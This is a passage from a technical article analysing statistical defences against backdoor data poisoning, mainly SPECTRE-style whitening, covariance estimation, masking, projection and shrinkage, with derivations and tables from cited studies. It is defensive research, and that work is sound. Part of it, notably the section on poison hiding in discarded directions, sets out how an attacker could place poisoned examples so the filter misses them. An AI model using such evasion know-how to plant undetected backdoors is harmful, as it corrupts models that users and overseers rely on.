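For n = 500 this is 498.0. The off-diagonal entries of P are also all equal, so any two whitened examples are the same squared distance apart, 2(n−1) = 998. *High dimensionality* (2019) illustrates this with three random data sets, showing that three points in a plane become an equilateral triangle. It concludes that, without outside information, nobody can separate outliers or identify clusters in data treated this way. *Whitening and second order optimization both make information in the dataset unusable* (2020) uses the same kind of projection matrix in a proof that whitening removes information a model could have learned from.

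The sign of this failure is a histogram of distances with a single spike at (n−1)²/n. It is easy to miss if the code goes straight to sorting, since rounding errors in the last digits still produce a ranking. Removing the 37 "largest" distances in the running example would do no better than removing 37 at random. (Pseudoinverse routines treat variances below some cutoff as zero. A high cutoff breaks the tie, but it amounts to reducing the dimension without having chosen k.)

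The result applies only to the examples used to compute S. New examples can still have different distances, which is why the pseudoinverse can seem to work in other applications. In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) used the pseudoinverse to recognise chatbot requests that fit no known category. They fine-tuned a language model on five examples per category and computed distances from its 768-dimensional representations. With a covariance from 60 examples, an unfamiliar request had a larger distance than a familiar one about 85% of the time. With the same fine-tuning but a covariance from about 30,000 examples, this happened 98.9% of the time.

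Talur and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the singular matrix. Singularity can't explain all of it, because most of the improvement came with the first 400 examples, when a 768 × 768 covariance is still singular. A poison filter could imitate their set-up by splitting the class in two and whitening each half with the other half's covariance. In the running example, each covariance would then be estimated from 250 examples, and multiplying by S⁺ would drop any part of a new example that lies outside the 249 directions in which those examples vary.

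### No direction stands out

Even when a class is large enough for S to be invertible, the problem from the two-dimensional example remains. Whitening the data with their own covariance gives them variance 1 in every direction, since S^(−1/2)SS^(−1/2) = I.

Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, use this to argue that SPECTRE needs a robust estimate. In their example, the clean data have the same variance in all directions except one, where it is much smaller, and every poisoned example sits at the same point along that direction. Wang and colleagues write that "all directions are equivalent" after ordinary whitening, so principal component analysis can find the poison only by chance.

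They bound the inner product between the chosen direction and the poison's direction by 2/d, which looks too small. For a random unit vector, the *squared* inner product averages 1/d, so in 50 dimensions a typical inner product is about 0.14 rather than 0.04. Their conclusion still holds with the corrected value. Suppose a projection reduces the running example to 50 dimensions and keeps the direction of the shift. Whitening with the contaminated covariance leaves the poison 4.2 units from the clean mean, as in the two-dimensional example, but along a random direction the separation is only about 0.6 units. Removing the 37 most extreme projections would catch about 3 of the 25 poisoned examples.

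Their argument covers only the top-direction score. SPECTRE's QUE score can still be informative. Its weights depend on (λ−1)/(λ_max−1), which is 0/0 when every variance λ is 1, so in practice they depend on which divisors the code uses. If it divides by n − 1 when whitening and by n when scoring, every variance is (n−1)/n and all the weights are equal. If it uses the same divisor for both, rounding errors determine the weights.

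With equal weights, QUE is the squared norm, which retains some information about the poison. In the same 50-dimensional version of the running example, ignoring sampling error, the squared norm averages about 49 for clean examples and 65 for poisoned ones, with a standard deviation of about 10 in each group. Removing the 37 examples with the largest squared norms catches about 11 of the 25 poisoned ones. Whitening with the true Σ gives averages of 50 and 150, and the same filter catches all 25.

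If a plot of the variances after whitening shows that they are all 1 to many decimal places, the data have been whitened with their own covariance, and the "top" direction may change when someone reorders the examples or runs the code on another machine. More data would not help, because S^(−1/2)SS^(−1/2) is the identity at any n.

### Poisoned examples mask one another

Outliers can hide one another by inflating the covariance, which statisticians call masking. The strength of this effect depends on the size of the group.

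Take m identical poisoned examples, and let D be their distance from the mean after whitening. Let u be the unit vector pointing towards them. The whitened data have variance 1 along u, so the squared projections of all n examples on u add up to n − 1. The poisoned examples alone contribute mD². Hence mD² ≤ n − 1, or

D² ≤ (n−1)/m.

If 25 points in a class of 500 are identical, each has a squared distance of at most 499/25 ≈ 20, however far away the attacker puts them. The projection matrix P now has trace k, so the squared distances across the whole class add up to (n−1)k and average (n−1)k/n, which is 49.9 in 50 dimensions. A filter that removes the largest distances would keep all the poison and discard clean examples. This happens whenever k is larger than n/m = 1/ε, which is 20 dimensions at a poison fraction of 5%.

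Accounting for the mean tightens the bound slightly. The other n − m examples have to balance the group, which uses up part of the variance along u, so the limit becomes (n−1)(n−m)/(nm), or 19.0 here. With m = 1 this is again (n−1)²/n, the largest squared distance a single point can have. When n is at most d + 1 and the points are in general position, every example is at that maximum. If the 25 poisoned examples in 1,000 dimensions were identical, they would have a squared distance of 19.0 and the clean ones 498.0. Any scatter among the poisoned examples that puts the points in general position, however small, raises their squared distance to 498.0 as well.

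Real poisoned examples have scatter, so the bound limits only how far their mean can lie from the class mean, and the scatter adds to each example's distance. The poisoned examples in the running example vary as much as the clean ones, which is why they averaged 65 rather than below 20.

The effect is strong even in one dimension. Under the bound, a single outlier in a sample of ten can lie at most 2.85 standard deviations from the mean, and two identical outliers at most 1.90, so a rule that flags points beyond three standard deviations would never flag any in a sample of that size. *Multiple Outliers in Small Samples* (2016) gives a general formula for the largest possible score with several outliers and shows that this maximum falls as the number of outliers grows.

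*Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (2017) shows masking in a two-variable set of wine measurements. Distances based on the ordinary mean and covariance reveal three mild outliers, while those based on a robust estimate reveal eight. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* (2008) describes a production line where ordinary distances revealed only a few isolated outliers, and notes that a plot of such distances could fail to show a whole group of deformed parts.

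These comparisons suggest plotting the ordinary distances against the robust ones and looking for a group of points whose ordinary distances are unremarkable but whose robust distances are extreme. The robust estimate in the wine example comes from the subset of points whose covariance has the smallest determinant. That works with two variables, but with 500 examples in 1,000 dimensions the covariance of every subset has a determinant of zero, so the determinant can't be used to choose a subset.

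Masking also gets worse as dimensions are added, because each one adds ordinary variation that obscures the shift. *ICS for Multivariate Outlier Detection with Application to Quality Control* (2016) studies this by comparing the squared distances of an outlier and an ordinary point as the dimension grows. The next table makes this comparison for the running example, giving the probability that a random poisoned example has a larger distance than a random clean one, assuming Gaussian data and no sampling error.

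| Covariance used for whitening | 50 dimensions | 1,000 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | over 99.9% | 93% |
| Contaminated | 86% | 60% |

A coin flip would score 50%.

### Sampling noise and what inversion does to it

Even an unpoisoned class gives a distorted sample covariance S when k is a sizeable fraction of n. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction. Each diagonal entry of S is then about 1, and each off-diagonal entry differs from zero by about 1/√n, so the squared entries sum to roughly k + k²/n. The squared eigenvalues have the same sum. The k eigenvalues therefore average 1 and their squares average about 1 + k/n, so their standard deviation is about √(k/n).

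The Marchenko–Pastur law gives the whole distribution of the eigenvalues of S when n and k are both large. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, the eigenvalues spread between (1 − √(k/n))² and (1 + √(k/n))². That range is 0.47 to 1.73 at k/n = 0.1 and 0.09 to 2.91 at k/n = 0.5.

Whitening divides by the square roots of these sample variances, so the smallest ones cause the largest errors. When the 500 examples happen to lie close together along a direction, giving a sample variance of 0.09, whitening stretches that direction by a factor of 3.4. A new clean example with ordinary variation then looks 3.4 times as extreme as it should. Large sample variances cause a milder error, since a variance of 2.91 compresses the data by a factor of only 1.7.

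The next table works this out for n = 500. Its last two columns use the large-sample result that the inverse eigenvalues average 1/(1 − k/n).

| k | Sample variances (true value 1) | Variance of new clean examples after whitening | Average squared distance, examples used in S | Average squared distance, new clean examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.47 to 1.73 | 0.58 to 2.1 | 50 | 56 |
| 250 | 0.09 to 2.91 | 0.34 to 11.7 | 250 | 500 |
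| 450 | 0.003 to 3.80 | 0.26 to 380 | 450 | 4,500 |

The gap between the last two columns indicates the problem. One can measure it by splitting the class in half, whitening one half with the covariance of the other, and comparing the average squared distance with k. In 50 dimensions, with 250 examples in each half, noise alone raises the average from 50 to about 63.

The same gap can mislead a filter that removes suspicious examples and re-estimates the covariance from the rest. If the filter removes a clean example by mistake, that example counts as new because the covariance is now estimated without it. At k = 250 its squared distance roughly doubles, which makes the removal look correct.

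Noise weakens detection even when the filter knows the direction of the shift. Suppose S is estimated from separate clean data and the filter projects new examples on S⁻¹ times the shift, which would be the best projection if S were correct. The squared difference between the two groups grows by a factor of 1/(1 − k/n)², but the clean variance along the projection grows by 1/(1 − k/n)³. The squared separation therefore falls from Δ² to (1 − k/n)Δ². In the running example, a squared separation of 100 falls to 90 at k = 50, 50 at k = 250 and 10 at k = 450.

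A robust estimator doesn't avoid any of this. Even if it identified all 25 poisoned examples perfectly, the sample variances of the remaining 475 clean ones would spread just as widely. *Optimal Recovery of Precision Matrix for Mahalanobis Distance* (2019) explains that, even with clean data, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance becomes exact as the sample grows only if the number of dimensions stays fixed. If the dimension grows along with the sample, the sample covariance does not converge to the true one. The paper adjusts the eigenvalues of S before using them, and shrinkage is a simple version of this that raises the small ones. Choosing a smaller k also narrows the spread, so smaller signatures are visible above the noise.

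### Ordinary and robust whitening in SPECTRE's experiments

Hayase and colleagues also compared the whitening steps on other attacks and poison counts. Each cell below gives the number of poisoned examples removed with the sample covariance, then with the robust one.

| Attack | 500 poisoned | 250 poisoned | 125 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 471 / 500 | 203 / 249 | 51 / 124 |
| Three pixels | 336 / 490 | 119 / 245 | 37 / 123 |
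| One periodic pattern | 421 / 493 | 105 / 248 | 67 / 124 |
| Two periodic patterns | 407 / 493 | 115 / 248 | 0 / 124 |
| Label-consistent (ℓ2) | 500 / 500 | 250 / 250 | 125 / 125 |
| Label-consistent (GAN) | 500 / 500 | 239 / 250 | 124 / 125 |

(The GAN version makes images hard to classify by blending them with a generative network instead of perturbing their pixels.)

Across the four pixel and periodic attacks, whitening with the sample covariance caught 82% of the poison with 500 poisoned examples, 54% with 250 and 31% with 125. Whitening with the robust estimate caught about 99% each time. Hayase and colleagues trained each of these models only once, and elsewhere they report catching 122 instead of 124 of the 125 poisoned examples in the one-pixel attack. Differences of a few examples therefore mean little, but most of the gaps here are far larger.

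The sample covariance did best against the largest attacks, even though a larger group of poisoned examples masks itself more effectively. This is partly because the filter removes more examples when there is more poison. With 500 poisoned examples, it removes 750 out of 5,500, or 14% of the class, and a modest difference between poisoned and clean examples is enough to put most of the poison in that 14%. With 125 poisoned examples, it removes only 3.7%.

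The number of directions the poison is spread over probably matters too, because the masking bound applies to each direction separately. In r directions, the squared projections of the whole class add up to r(n−1), so m poisoned examples can have an average squared distance of up to r(n−1)/m. For 125 poisoned examples among 5,125, that limit is 41 if they stand out in one direction and 410 if they stand out in ten. Filtering by squared norm, which adds up all directions, can therefore still find poison that is spread over many of them.

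Hayase and colleagues' analysis of the scores fits this account, though they don't explain why ordinary whitening sometimes works. In the one-pixel attack with 500 poisoned examples, the poison varied strongly in many directions after robust whitening. The top principal direction was 36° from the line between the two means, yet the plain squared norm missed only 3 poisoned examples. In a three-pixel attack with 62 poisoned examples, the poison varied strongly in only one direction, and the squared norm did much worse.

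The label-consistent attacks were easier to filter. With 500 poisoned examples, the filter caught all of them in both versions without any whitening, so even a poor covariance estimate was good enough. Ordinary whitening caught none of the 125 poisoned examples in the two-pattern attack, although removing 188 examples at random would have caught four or five. This is only one run, but we would expect this result if masking had made the poison look more ordinary than the average clean image.

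All these classes have at least 5,000 examples, and the plots that Hayase and colleagues use to choose k stop at 100 dimensions. At k = 100 and n = 5,000, if the true variance is 1 in every direction, sampling noise makes the estimated variances range only from 0.74 to 1.30, so the sample covariance did worse than the robust estimate mainly because of the poison. In a class of 500, the range for the same 100 dimensions would be 0.31 to 2.09, and sampling noise would make the robust estimate less accurate too.

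## Reducing the dimension before whitening

The usual remedy for a small class is to estimate the covariance in fewer dimensions. SPECTRE keeps only the k directions in which the class varies most. In 50 dimensions, the sample covariance of 500 examples is invertible, sampling noise is moderate, and some of the sample-complexity rates for robust estimation fall below the class size. But because the projection comes before whitening, it ranks directions by raw variance and can discard the low-variance directions where poison often lies.

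### The procedure

The filter of Hayase and colleagues takes the representations of one class, a dimension k and an assumed poison fraction ε. It then runs as follows:

1. Subtract the class mean from every representation.
2. Find the top k singular vectors of the centred data, which are the k orthogonal directions with the largest sample variance. Replace each representation by its k coordinates along them.
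3. Estimate the clean mean and covariance of these coordinates with a robust estimator.
4. Subtract the estimated mean and whiten with the estimated covariance.
5. Give each example a QUE score.
6. Remove the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisoned examples, and retrain.

Step 3 works with products of pairs of coordinates. A direct implementation would store a matrix with k⁴ entries, which is a trillion when the dimension k is 1,000 and about 6 million when k is 50. Hayase and colleagues found a way to avoid storing this matrix, but the running time still grows with k.

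The assumed ε affects both the robust estimator and the number of examples removed. In the experiments it matched the real number of poisoned examples, which a defender would have to guess. If the guess is too low, some poison remains. For example, a defender who assumes 10 poisoned examples when there are 25 removes 15 and misses at least 10. Guessing too high mainly removes extra clean data. In three pixel attacks, Hayase and colleagues found that once the filter had removed as many examples as were poisoned, removing more made little difference. This tests only step 6, not how a wrong ε affects the robust estimator.

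### What the projection discards

Take the eigenvectors of the clean covariance Σ as axes. Let λⱼ be the clean variance along axis j, and aⱼ the component of the poison's shift along it. Whitening divides aⱼ by √λⱼ, so the separation is a sum with one term per axis:

Δ² = a₁²/λ₁ + a₂²/λ₂ + … + a_d²/λ_d.

Dropping an axis removes its term from the separation, and no term is negative, so a projection can never increase the separation. Keeping only the directions with the largest variance removes the terms with the smallest denominators, which can be the largest terms.

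Suppose the shift in the running example still had length 1 but with equal components along all 1,000 axes, so that each aⱼ² was 0.001. The 50 axes with variance 10 would contribute 0.005 to the separation, the 450 with variance 0.1 would contribute 4.5, and the 500 with variance 0.01 would contribute 50. A common rule of thumb is to keep enough directions to cover 90% of the total variance. Here it would keep the first 50, which account for 91% of the variance but 0.01% of the separation.

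The filter ranks the directions of the mixture, not those of the clean data, and this helps a little because the poison adds variance of its own. If the whole shift lies along one axis with clean variance λ, the mixture's variance there is λ + ε(1−ε)a². The direction survives only if this is among the k largest variances. Writing v_k for the smallest variance that the projection keeps and dividing by λ gives the condition

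1 + ε(1−ε)Δ² > v_k/λ.

In the running example, the left side is 5.75. The right side is 10/0.01 = 1,000 if k is 50, and 0.1/0.01 = 10 if k is anywhere from 51 to 500. The poison fails the inequality in both cases. Its direction has variance 0.01 + 0.0475 = 0.0575, which ranks 501st, behind 50 directions with variance 10 and 450 with variance 0.1. A class of 500 examples varies in only 499 directions, so no available k is large enough to include the poison's direction. The projection therefore discards a shift of ten standard deviations, and the later steps do no better than removing examples at random.

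This ranking assumes that the filter has the mixture's exact principal directions. With 500 examples it can estimate the top 50 well, because their variance is a hundred times that of any other direction. Among the remaining directions, sampling noise mixes those with variance 0.1 and those with variance 0.01, so at larger k the reduction would keep part of the shift by chance.

The attack would survive if the shift were larger. A shift of 1.38 units, or 13.8 standard deviations of the clean data, would raise its direction to 51st place, but reaching the top 50 would take a shift of 14.5 units, or 145 standard deviations.

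### Noise grows with the number of dimensions

Keeping more directions (a larger k) makes the projection more likely to preserve the poison's shift, but makes the shift harder to detect afterwards. Suppose the projection preserves the shift and the defender whitens with the true Σ. The mixture then has variance 1 + ε(1−ε)Δ² along the shift and 1 in every orthogonal direction. With unlimited data, the top principal direction would be the shift, but with n examples, sampling noise alone raises the largest sample variance to about (1 + √(k/n))².

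The poison raises the largest sample variance above that level only if

ε(1−ε)Δ² > √(k/n).

Below this threshold, the top sample variance is the same as without poison, and the top direction is almost unrelated to the shift. A rough argument explains the size of the threshold. In a sample, the coordinate along the shift has a chance covariance of about 1/√n with each of the other k − 1 coordinates. Together, these covariances form a vector of length about √(k/n), which pulls the top direction away from the shift, so the signature has to be stronger than that pull.

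Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2008), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, proved that the top eigenvalue changes behaviour abruptly at this point. Their proof covers complex Gaussian data with at least as many examples as dimensions, and they only conjectured the same threshold for real data. Neither condition holds for a class of 500 real-valued examples in 1,000 dimensions. Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, proved the threshold for real data, Gaussian or not, and for any ratio of dimensions to examples. They also showed that above the threshold, the top sample variance approaches ℓ + cℓ/(ℓ−1), where ℓ is the true variance and c = k/n.

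One of the paper's simulations uses 1,000 examples in 2,000 dimensions, the same ratio as the running example. All true variances were 1 except for three, which were 0.1, 3 and 4. At this ratio, a variance has to exceed 2.41 to be visible. The theory predicts that the variances of 3 and 4 will appear as 6 and 6.67, and in a Gaussian sample they appeared as 5.85 and 6.40.

The next table gives the threshold for a class of 500 with 25 poisoned examples, assuming Σ is known and the projection keeps the shift.

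| k | Threshold √(k/n) | Smallest visible Δ² | Same, in clean standard deviations | Top sample variance without poison | Top sample variance, running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.32 | 6.7 | 2.6 | 1.73 | 5.87 |
| 250 | 0.71 | 14.9 | 3.9 | 2.91 | 6.36 |
| 1,000 | 1.41 | 29.8 | 5.5 | 5.83 | 8.17 |

A shift of five standard deviations would therefore be visible in 250 dimensions but not in 1,000. For such an attack, reducing the dimension lets the filter find poison it would otherwise miss, provided the projection happens to keep the direction of the shift.

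The threshold concerns the top principal direction and does not limit scores such as the squared norm, which need no direction.

Whitening with an estimated covariance raises the threshold. Nadakuditi and Silverstein (2009), in *Fundamental limit of sample generalized eigenvalue based detection of signals in noise*, study a detector that whitens with the covariance of N separate samples known to contain only noise. They prove that the signature then has to exceed a threshold of (y + √(c + y − cy))/(1 − y), where c = k/n and y = k/N. If the defender had 500 further examples that were certainly clean, the threshold would rise from 0.32 to 0.60 in 50 dimensions and from 0.71 to 2.7 in 250. In 1,000 dimensions, the covariance of the clean examples would be singular and the formula would not apply.

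### The cost of not knowing Σ

In all 1,000 dimensions, the running example has a signature of 4.75 against a threshold of 1.41, so there would be no need to reduce the dimension if Σ were known. According to a related formula for eigenvectors, 64% of the top sample direction's squared length would lie along the shift. The poisoned and clean examples would still be about eight standard deviations apart when projected on that direction, and the filter would catch all 25 poisoned examples without being given the direction of the shift in advance.

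So the filter fails because it has to learn which directions have low clean variance from the same 500 examples, not because 500 examples are too noisy or the attack is too weak. Baik and Silverstein's results show why this is hard. When there are fewer dimensions than examples, a single unusually small variance can show up as an unusually small sample variance. With half as many dimensions as examples, a true variance of 0.1 among variances of 1 appears as about 0.04, clearly below the rest. When there are more dimensions than examples, it doesn't show up in the sample variances, however small it is.

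In *Clustering a mixture of Gaussians with unknown covariance*, Davis, Díaz and Wang (2021) study how not knowing the covariance affects a related problem. The task is to separate points drawn from two equally large Gaussian clusters with the same covariance. One of their cases has nearly the same geometry as the running example. Each cluster's centre lies 1 unit from the midpoint, along a direction with variance 0.01, while the other direction has variance 1. If the covariance is known, somewhat more than d examples are enough for efficient clustering. If it is unknown, that many are still enough in principle, but the method that achieves this appears to need exponential time. Their efficient method needs about d² examples, and they conjecture that no polynomial-time method can do better than guessing with far fewer.

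The slow method fits the best mean and covariance to each candidate split of the data, then picks the split with the highest likelihood. This amounts to maximising yᵀHy, where y labels each example +1 or −1 and H is the projection onto the space spanned by the columns of the data matrix. If there are at least as many dimensions as examples, H is normally the identity, so yᵀHy equals n for every labelling. In the running example, all splits would fit equally well, for the same reason that all examples had the same distance after whitening with the pseudoinverse. The method would need more examples, fewer dimensions, or outside information about Σ, and even unlimited computing time would not help.

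In fewer dimensions, a method that allows for unequal variances can do well. Davis and colleagues took 1,000 pictures of T-shirts and 1,000 of pullovers from a set of 784-pixel greyscale images and projected them onto the top two principal directions. The k-means algorithm, which relies on ordinary distances, put 44.8% of the pictures in the wrong group. Their efficient method, which does not depend on the scale of the axes, misplaced 7.1%. The two groups overlapped in ordinary distance, but the projection had kept the direction that separates them. However, two groups of equal size are much easier to separate than 5% poison is from clean data, and no attacker was trying to hide the difference.

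### How SPECTRE chooses k

The defender does not know which examples are poisoned, so there is no direct way to see which k works. Hayase and colleagues use a substitute:

1. For each k up to a chosen maximum, run the filter and set aside the examples that it would remove.
2. Compute the ordinary covariance of the remaining examples in k dimensions.
3. Whiten the whole class with it, including the examples set aside, and take the mean QUE score.
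4. Choose the k with the highest mean.

If the filter has set aside the right examples, the remaining covariance is close to the clean one and the poison stands out after whitening. Suppose a projection of the running example to 50 dimensions had kept the shift, and there were no sampling noise. If the filter set aside all the poison, the whitened class would have variance 5.75 along the shift and 1 in every other direction, and the mean QUE score would be about 3.5. If it set aside clean examples instead, the poison would inflate the covariance used for whitening, and the mean score would be about 1. The mean score would also be about 1 if the projection had discarded the shift.

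The right k depends on the attack. Against the GAN version of the label-consistent attack, with 500 poisoned images, the filter worked only for k up to about 55. Against an attack with 31 poisoned images, each carrying one of two trigger pixels, k had to be at least 85. The second attack needs a larger k because fewer poisoned examples, split between two triggers, add less variance, so their direction ranks lower. Hayase and colleagues think a larger k fails against the first attack because the clean data has heavy tails in the lower-ranked directions, and these distort the robust estimate.

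Their comparison over several attacks gives the share of the poison removed for each choice:

| Choice of k | Average | Worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 76.5% | 0% |
| Always 100 | 86.8% | 4.0% |
| Highest mean QUE score | 98.2% | 87.1% |
| Best k for each attack, chosen by someone who knows the poison | 98.6% | 90.3% |

The automatic choice of k comes close to the best one, and the worst cases show that fixing k is risky. But the comparison cannot include the nine other pairs of classes on which Hayase and colleagues repeated the pixel attacks. With 125 poisoned images and three trigger pixels, SPECTRE removed fewer than half of the poisoned images for five of these pairs, including two for which it removed none. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the network had already merged the poisoned and clean images before the layer they examined, in which case no k would help. They do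 not report the best k for these pairs, so it is unclear how much of the failure comes from the projection.

The same score also identifies the class under attack. Hayase and colleagues compute the highest mean QUE score for every label and filter the label with the largest value. This picked the right label in every attack whose backdoor worked more than 33% of the time.

All these classes had 5,000 clean examples, so even k = 100 left about 50 examples per dimension. In a class of 500, the selection rule has a bias that hardly matters at 5,000. Suppose the class is entirely clean and the filter sets aside 37 examples at random. These then count as new examples and look too far away after whitening. The variance in the 37 directions they span averages about 1.04 in 50 dimensions, but about 2.0 in 250. The mean QUE score therefore tends to rise with k even without poison, and the rule may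 choose too large a k. For the same reason, the smallest class in a data set with unequal class sizes might look like the poisoned one.

One could correct for this by running the rule on simulated clean data of the same size and comparing the scores, or by limiting k to a small fraction of n. With n = 500, a limit of 50 would have ruled out the k of 85 or more that the weaker attack required.

### Robust principal components and splitting the data

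The poisoned examples help determine the k directions. Hayase and colleagues replaced the ordinary projection with robust principal component analysis, which tries to find the top directions of the clean data alone, but saw no improvement.

In a poison filter, an ordinary projection can be better than a robust one, because the variance added by the poison can help it retain the direction needed for detection. Suppose the shift in the running example were 1.5 instead of 1. With unlimited data, the mixture would have variance 0.01 + 0.107 = 0.117 along the shift, which ranks 51st, so an ordinary projection to 51 dimensions would keep that direction. A perfect robust method would estimate only the clean variance of 0.01 and discard the direction. Robust components would help against poison that inflates the variance along irrelevant directions and so pushes the important one out of the top k.

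Another concern is that the projection and the covariance estimate use the same examples. The singular vectors fit noise in the sample as well as its true structure, so the projected examples no longer behave like independent draws from a Gaussian, which the theorem behind the robust estimator assumes. The standard solution is to split the class in two, learn the directions from one half, and project the other half onto them. Hayase and colleagues say that the theory calls for this, but it did not improve results in practice either.

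Splitting also does much more harm in a small class. The two halves get different projections, so each needs its own covariance estimate. In 50 dimensions, with 250 examples in each half, the visibility threshold rises from 0.32 to √(50/250) = 0.45, and the estimates of the directions and the covariance both become noisier.

### Random projection

A random projection multiplies every representation by a k × d matrix of independent Gaussian numbers. The matrix does not depend on the data, so the projection treats all directions alike and does not completely discard those with low variance. However, it mixes them with all the others, and the high-variance directions then obscure most of the shift.

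The share of the separation that survives depends on the clean variance λ along the shift. In high dimensions this share is about λ/(λ + κ), where κ is chosen so that the shares for all d directions add up to k. For the running example, κ is about 3.65 at k = 50 and 0.16 at k = 250. The next table compares this with keeping the exact top 50 principal directions.

| Clean variance along the shift | Top 50 directions | Random, k = 50 | Random, k = 250 |
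|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 73% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 2.7% | 38% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 0.3% | 5.8% |

The running example starts with a separation of 100, which a random projection reduces to 0.3 in 50 dimensions and 5.8 in 250. The smallest visible separations in those dimensions are 6.7 and 14.9, respectively, so the poison would be invisible in both cases, even to a defender who knew the exact clean covariance of the projected data.

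The case for random projection comes mostly from a different problem. Lopes, Jacob and Wainwright (2011), in *A More Powerful Two-Sample Test in High Dimensions using Random Projection*, want to know whether two groups of examples have the same mean when there are more dimensions than examples. They project both groups at random and then apply Hotelling's test, which measures the squared distance between the two group means after whitening. For small separations, its chance of detecting a difference is about

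Φ(−z + b(1−b) · √((1−y)/(2y)) · Δₖ² · √n).

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, z sets the false alarm rate, b is the share of examples in one group, y is k/n, and Δₖ² is the separation that remains after the projection. A larger k increases Δₖ² but shrinks the factor √((1−y)/(2y)), because the covariance estimate gets noisier. If Δₖ² grows in proportion to k, the two effects balance at k = n/2. In simulations with 50 examples per group in 200 dimensions, k = n/2 was the best of five choices when all variances were equal, and close to the best when they fell off quickly.

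This choice of k does not carry over to a poison filter, because the test is given each example's group in advance. If the 25 poisoned examples were already identified, a random projection to about 250 dimensions would let the test detect that they differ from the rest more than 90% of the time, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. At k = 50, it would detect the difference only about 15% of the time. Because the groups are known, the test can subtract each group's mean before estimating the covariance, so the shift between groups does not inflate the estimate. A filter has to find the 25 among 500 without knowing the groups, so it cannot make this correction.

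Random projection has better guarantees because its matrix does not depend on the data. Clean Gaussian examples are still independent Gaussian draws after the projection, so the theorem for robust estimation applies in k dimensions without splitting the class. An attacker also cannot influence which directions the filter keeps. But the guarantee covers only the accuracy of the covariance in those k dimensions, and the separation lost in the projection is not recovered.

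*A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for machine-written text, hallucinations, watermarks and adversarial examples. The detector randomly projects a network's representations to save computing time and improve numerical stability. It then robustly estimates the covariance of a reference set and scores each sample by its Mahalanobis distance. The calculation above suggests that anyone using this method to look for poison should also check how quickly the variances fall off. A random projection from 1,000 to 250 dimensions keeps a quarter of the separation if all variances are equal, but only about a seventeenth in the running example.

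### When poison can hide in the discarded directions

Any filter that keeps the top k directions leaves some room for an attacker. If the smallest variance it keeps is v_k, poison along a direction with clean variance λ stays outside the projection as long as

a² < (v_k − λ)/(ε(1−ε)).

The attacker has the most room when the variances fall off slowly among the kept directions and steeply after them, and when there are few poisoned examples. At ε = 0.05 and k = 50, an attacker in the running example could shift the poison by up to 145 clean standard deviations. With 5 poisoned examples instead of 25, the limit would more than double.

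To hide poison in the discarded directions deliberately, an attacker would need a fair idea of the class's variances and some control over where the network places the poisoned examples. In the threat model of Hayase and colleagues, the attacker has the training data, which provides much of the information about the variances. Controlling the placement is harder, because the attacker chooses inputs and labels while training determines the representations, and the shift still has to be large enough for later layers to act on it. But poison can end up in discarded directions without such planning. The two-pixel attack with 31 images escaped every projection to fewer than about 85 dimensions, although no one had designed it against a particular k.

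## Shrinking the covariance estimate

Unlike projection, which drops directions, shrinkage keeps them all and pulls the estimated variances towards a common value, raising the small ones and lowering the large ones. It takes one line of code and always gives an invertible matrix. Its weakness in a poison filter is that it raises the estimated variance by the largest proportion in the low-variance directions where poison often lies.

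### Linear shrinkage and the Ledoit–Wolf intensity

Linear shrinkage replaces the sample covariance S with

(1−ρ)S + ρτI,

where τ is the average variance over all d directions and the shrinkage intensity ρ lies between 0 and 1. At ρ = 0 nothing changes, and at ρ = 1 the estimate has the same variance τ in every direction. (The target need not be τI. It could be a covariance estimated from other classes, for example.)

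The shrunk matrix has the same principal directions as S. The sample variance s along each direction becomes (1−ρ)s + ρτ, which is at least ρτ because s is never negative. The matrix is therefore invertible however few examples there are. In the running example, S has zero variance in 501 directions, and shrinkage gives each one variance ρτ. The squared distances of the 500 examples are then no longer all equal.

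Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, derived the ρ that minimises the expected squared error, summed over all matrix entries. Two quantities determine it:

- V, the expected squared distance between S and Σ, which is the sampling error.
- B, the squared distance between Σ and τI, which is the error of the target.

The error of the shrunk matrix is (1−ρ)(S − Σ) + ρ(τI − Σ). S equals Σ on average, so the cross term vanishes when we square this and take the expectation, leaving (1−ρ)²V + ρ²B. Setting the derivative to zero gives

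ρ = V/(V + B).

The target gets more weight as sampling error increases. Shrinking with this ρ reduces the expected squared error by a fraction of exactly ρ.

In the running example, τ is 550/1,000 = 0.55. The squared variances sum to about 5,005, so B = 5,005 − 550²/1,000 ≈ 4,702. For Gaussian data, V is (5,005 + 550²)/500 ≈ 615. The intensity is 615/(615 + 4,702) ≈ 0.116, so the best linear shrinkage removes only 11.6% of the squared error.

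A defender doesn't know Σ, so has to estimate V and B. Ledoit and Wolf estimate V + B by the squared distance between S and its own target. They estimate V from how much the matrices xxᵀ of individual examples differ from their average S. They prove that using these estimates instead of the true values adds no error in the limit, as n and d grow together with d/n bounded. The proof needs some conditions on the higher moments but does not assume Gaussian data.

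*Shrinkage Algorithms for MMSE Covariance Estimation* (Chen, Wiesel and colleagues, 2009) gives an exact formula for the best shrinkage intensity when the data are Gaussian, which also comes to 0.116 here. It also proposes two refinements of the Ledoit–Wolf estimate for very small samples. With a single example, the measured spread between examples is zero, so the Ledoit–Wolf formula doesn't shrink at all, while the paper's oracle-approximating version shrinks completely. With 500 examples, the refinements hardly matter, and both of them give about 0.116 in the running example.

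### What shrinkage does to the poison's direction

To see what shrinkage itself does, suppose the defender shrinks the true clean covariance Σ instead of a sample estimate. This isolates the bias from shrinkage and leaves out both sampling noise and contamination. With ρ = 0.116, the estimated variances become:

| Clean variance | Number of directions | After shrinkage | Variance of the class after whitening |
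|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 8.91 | 1.12 |
| 0.1 | 450 | 0.152 | 0.66 |
| 0.01, with the poison's shift | 1 | 0.072 | 0.79 |
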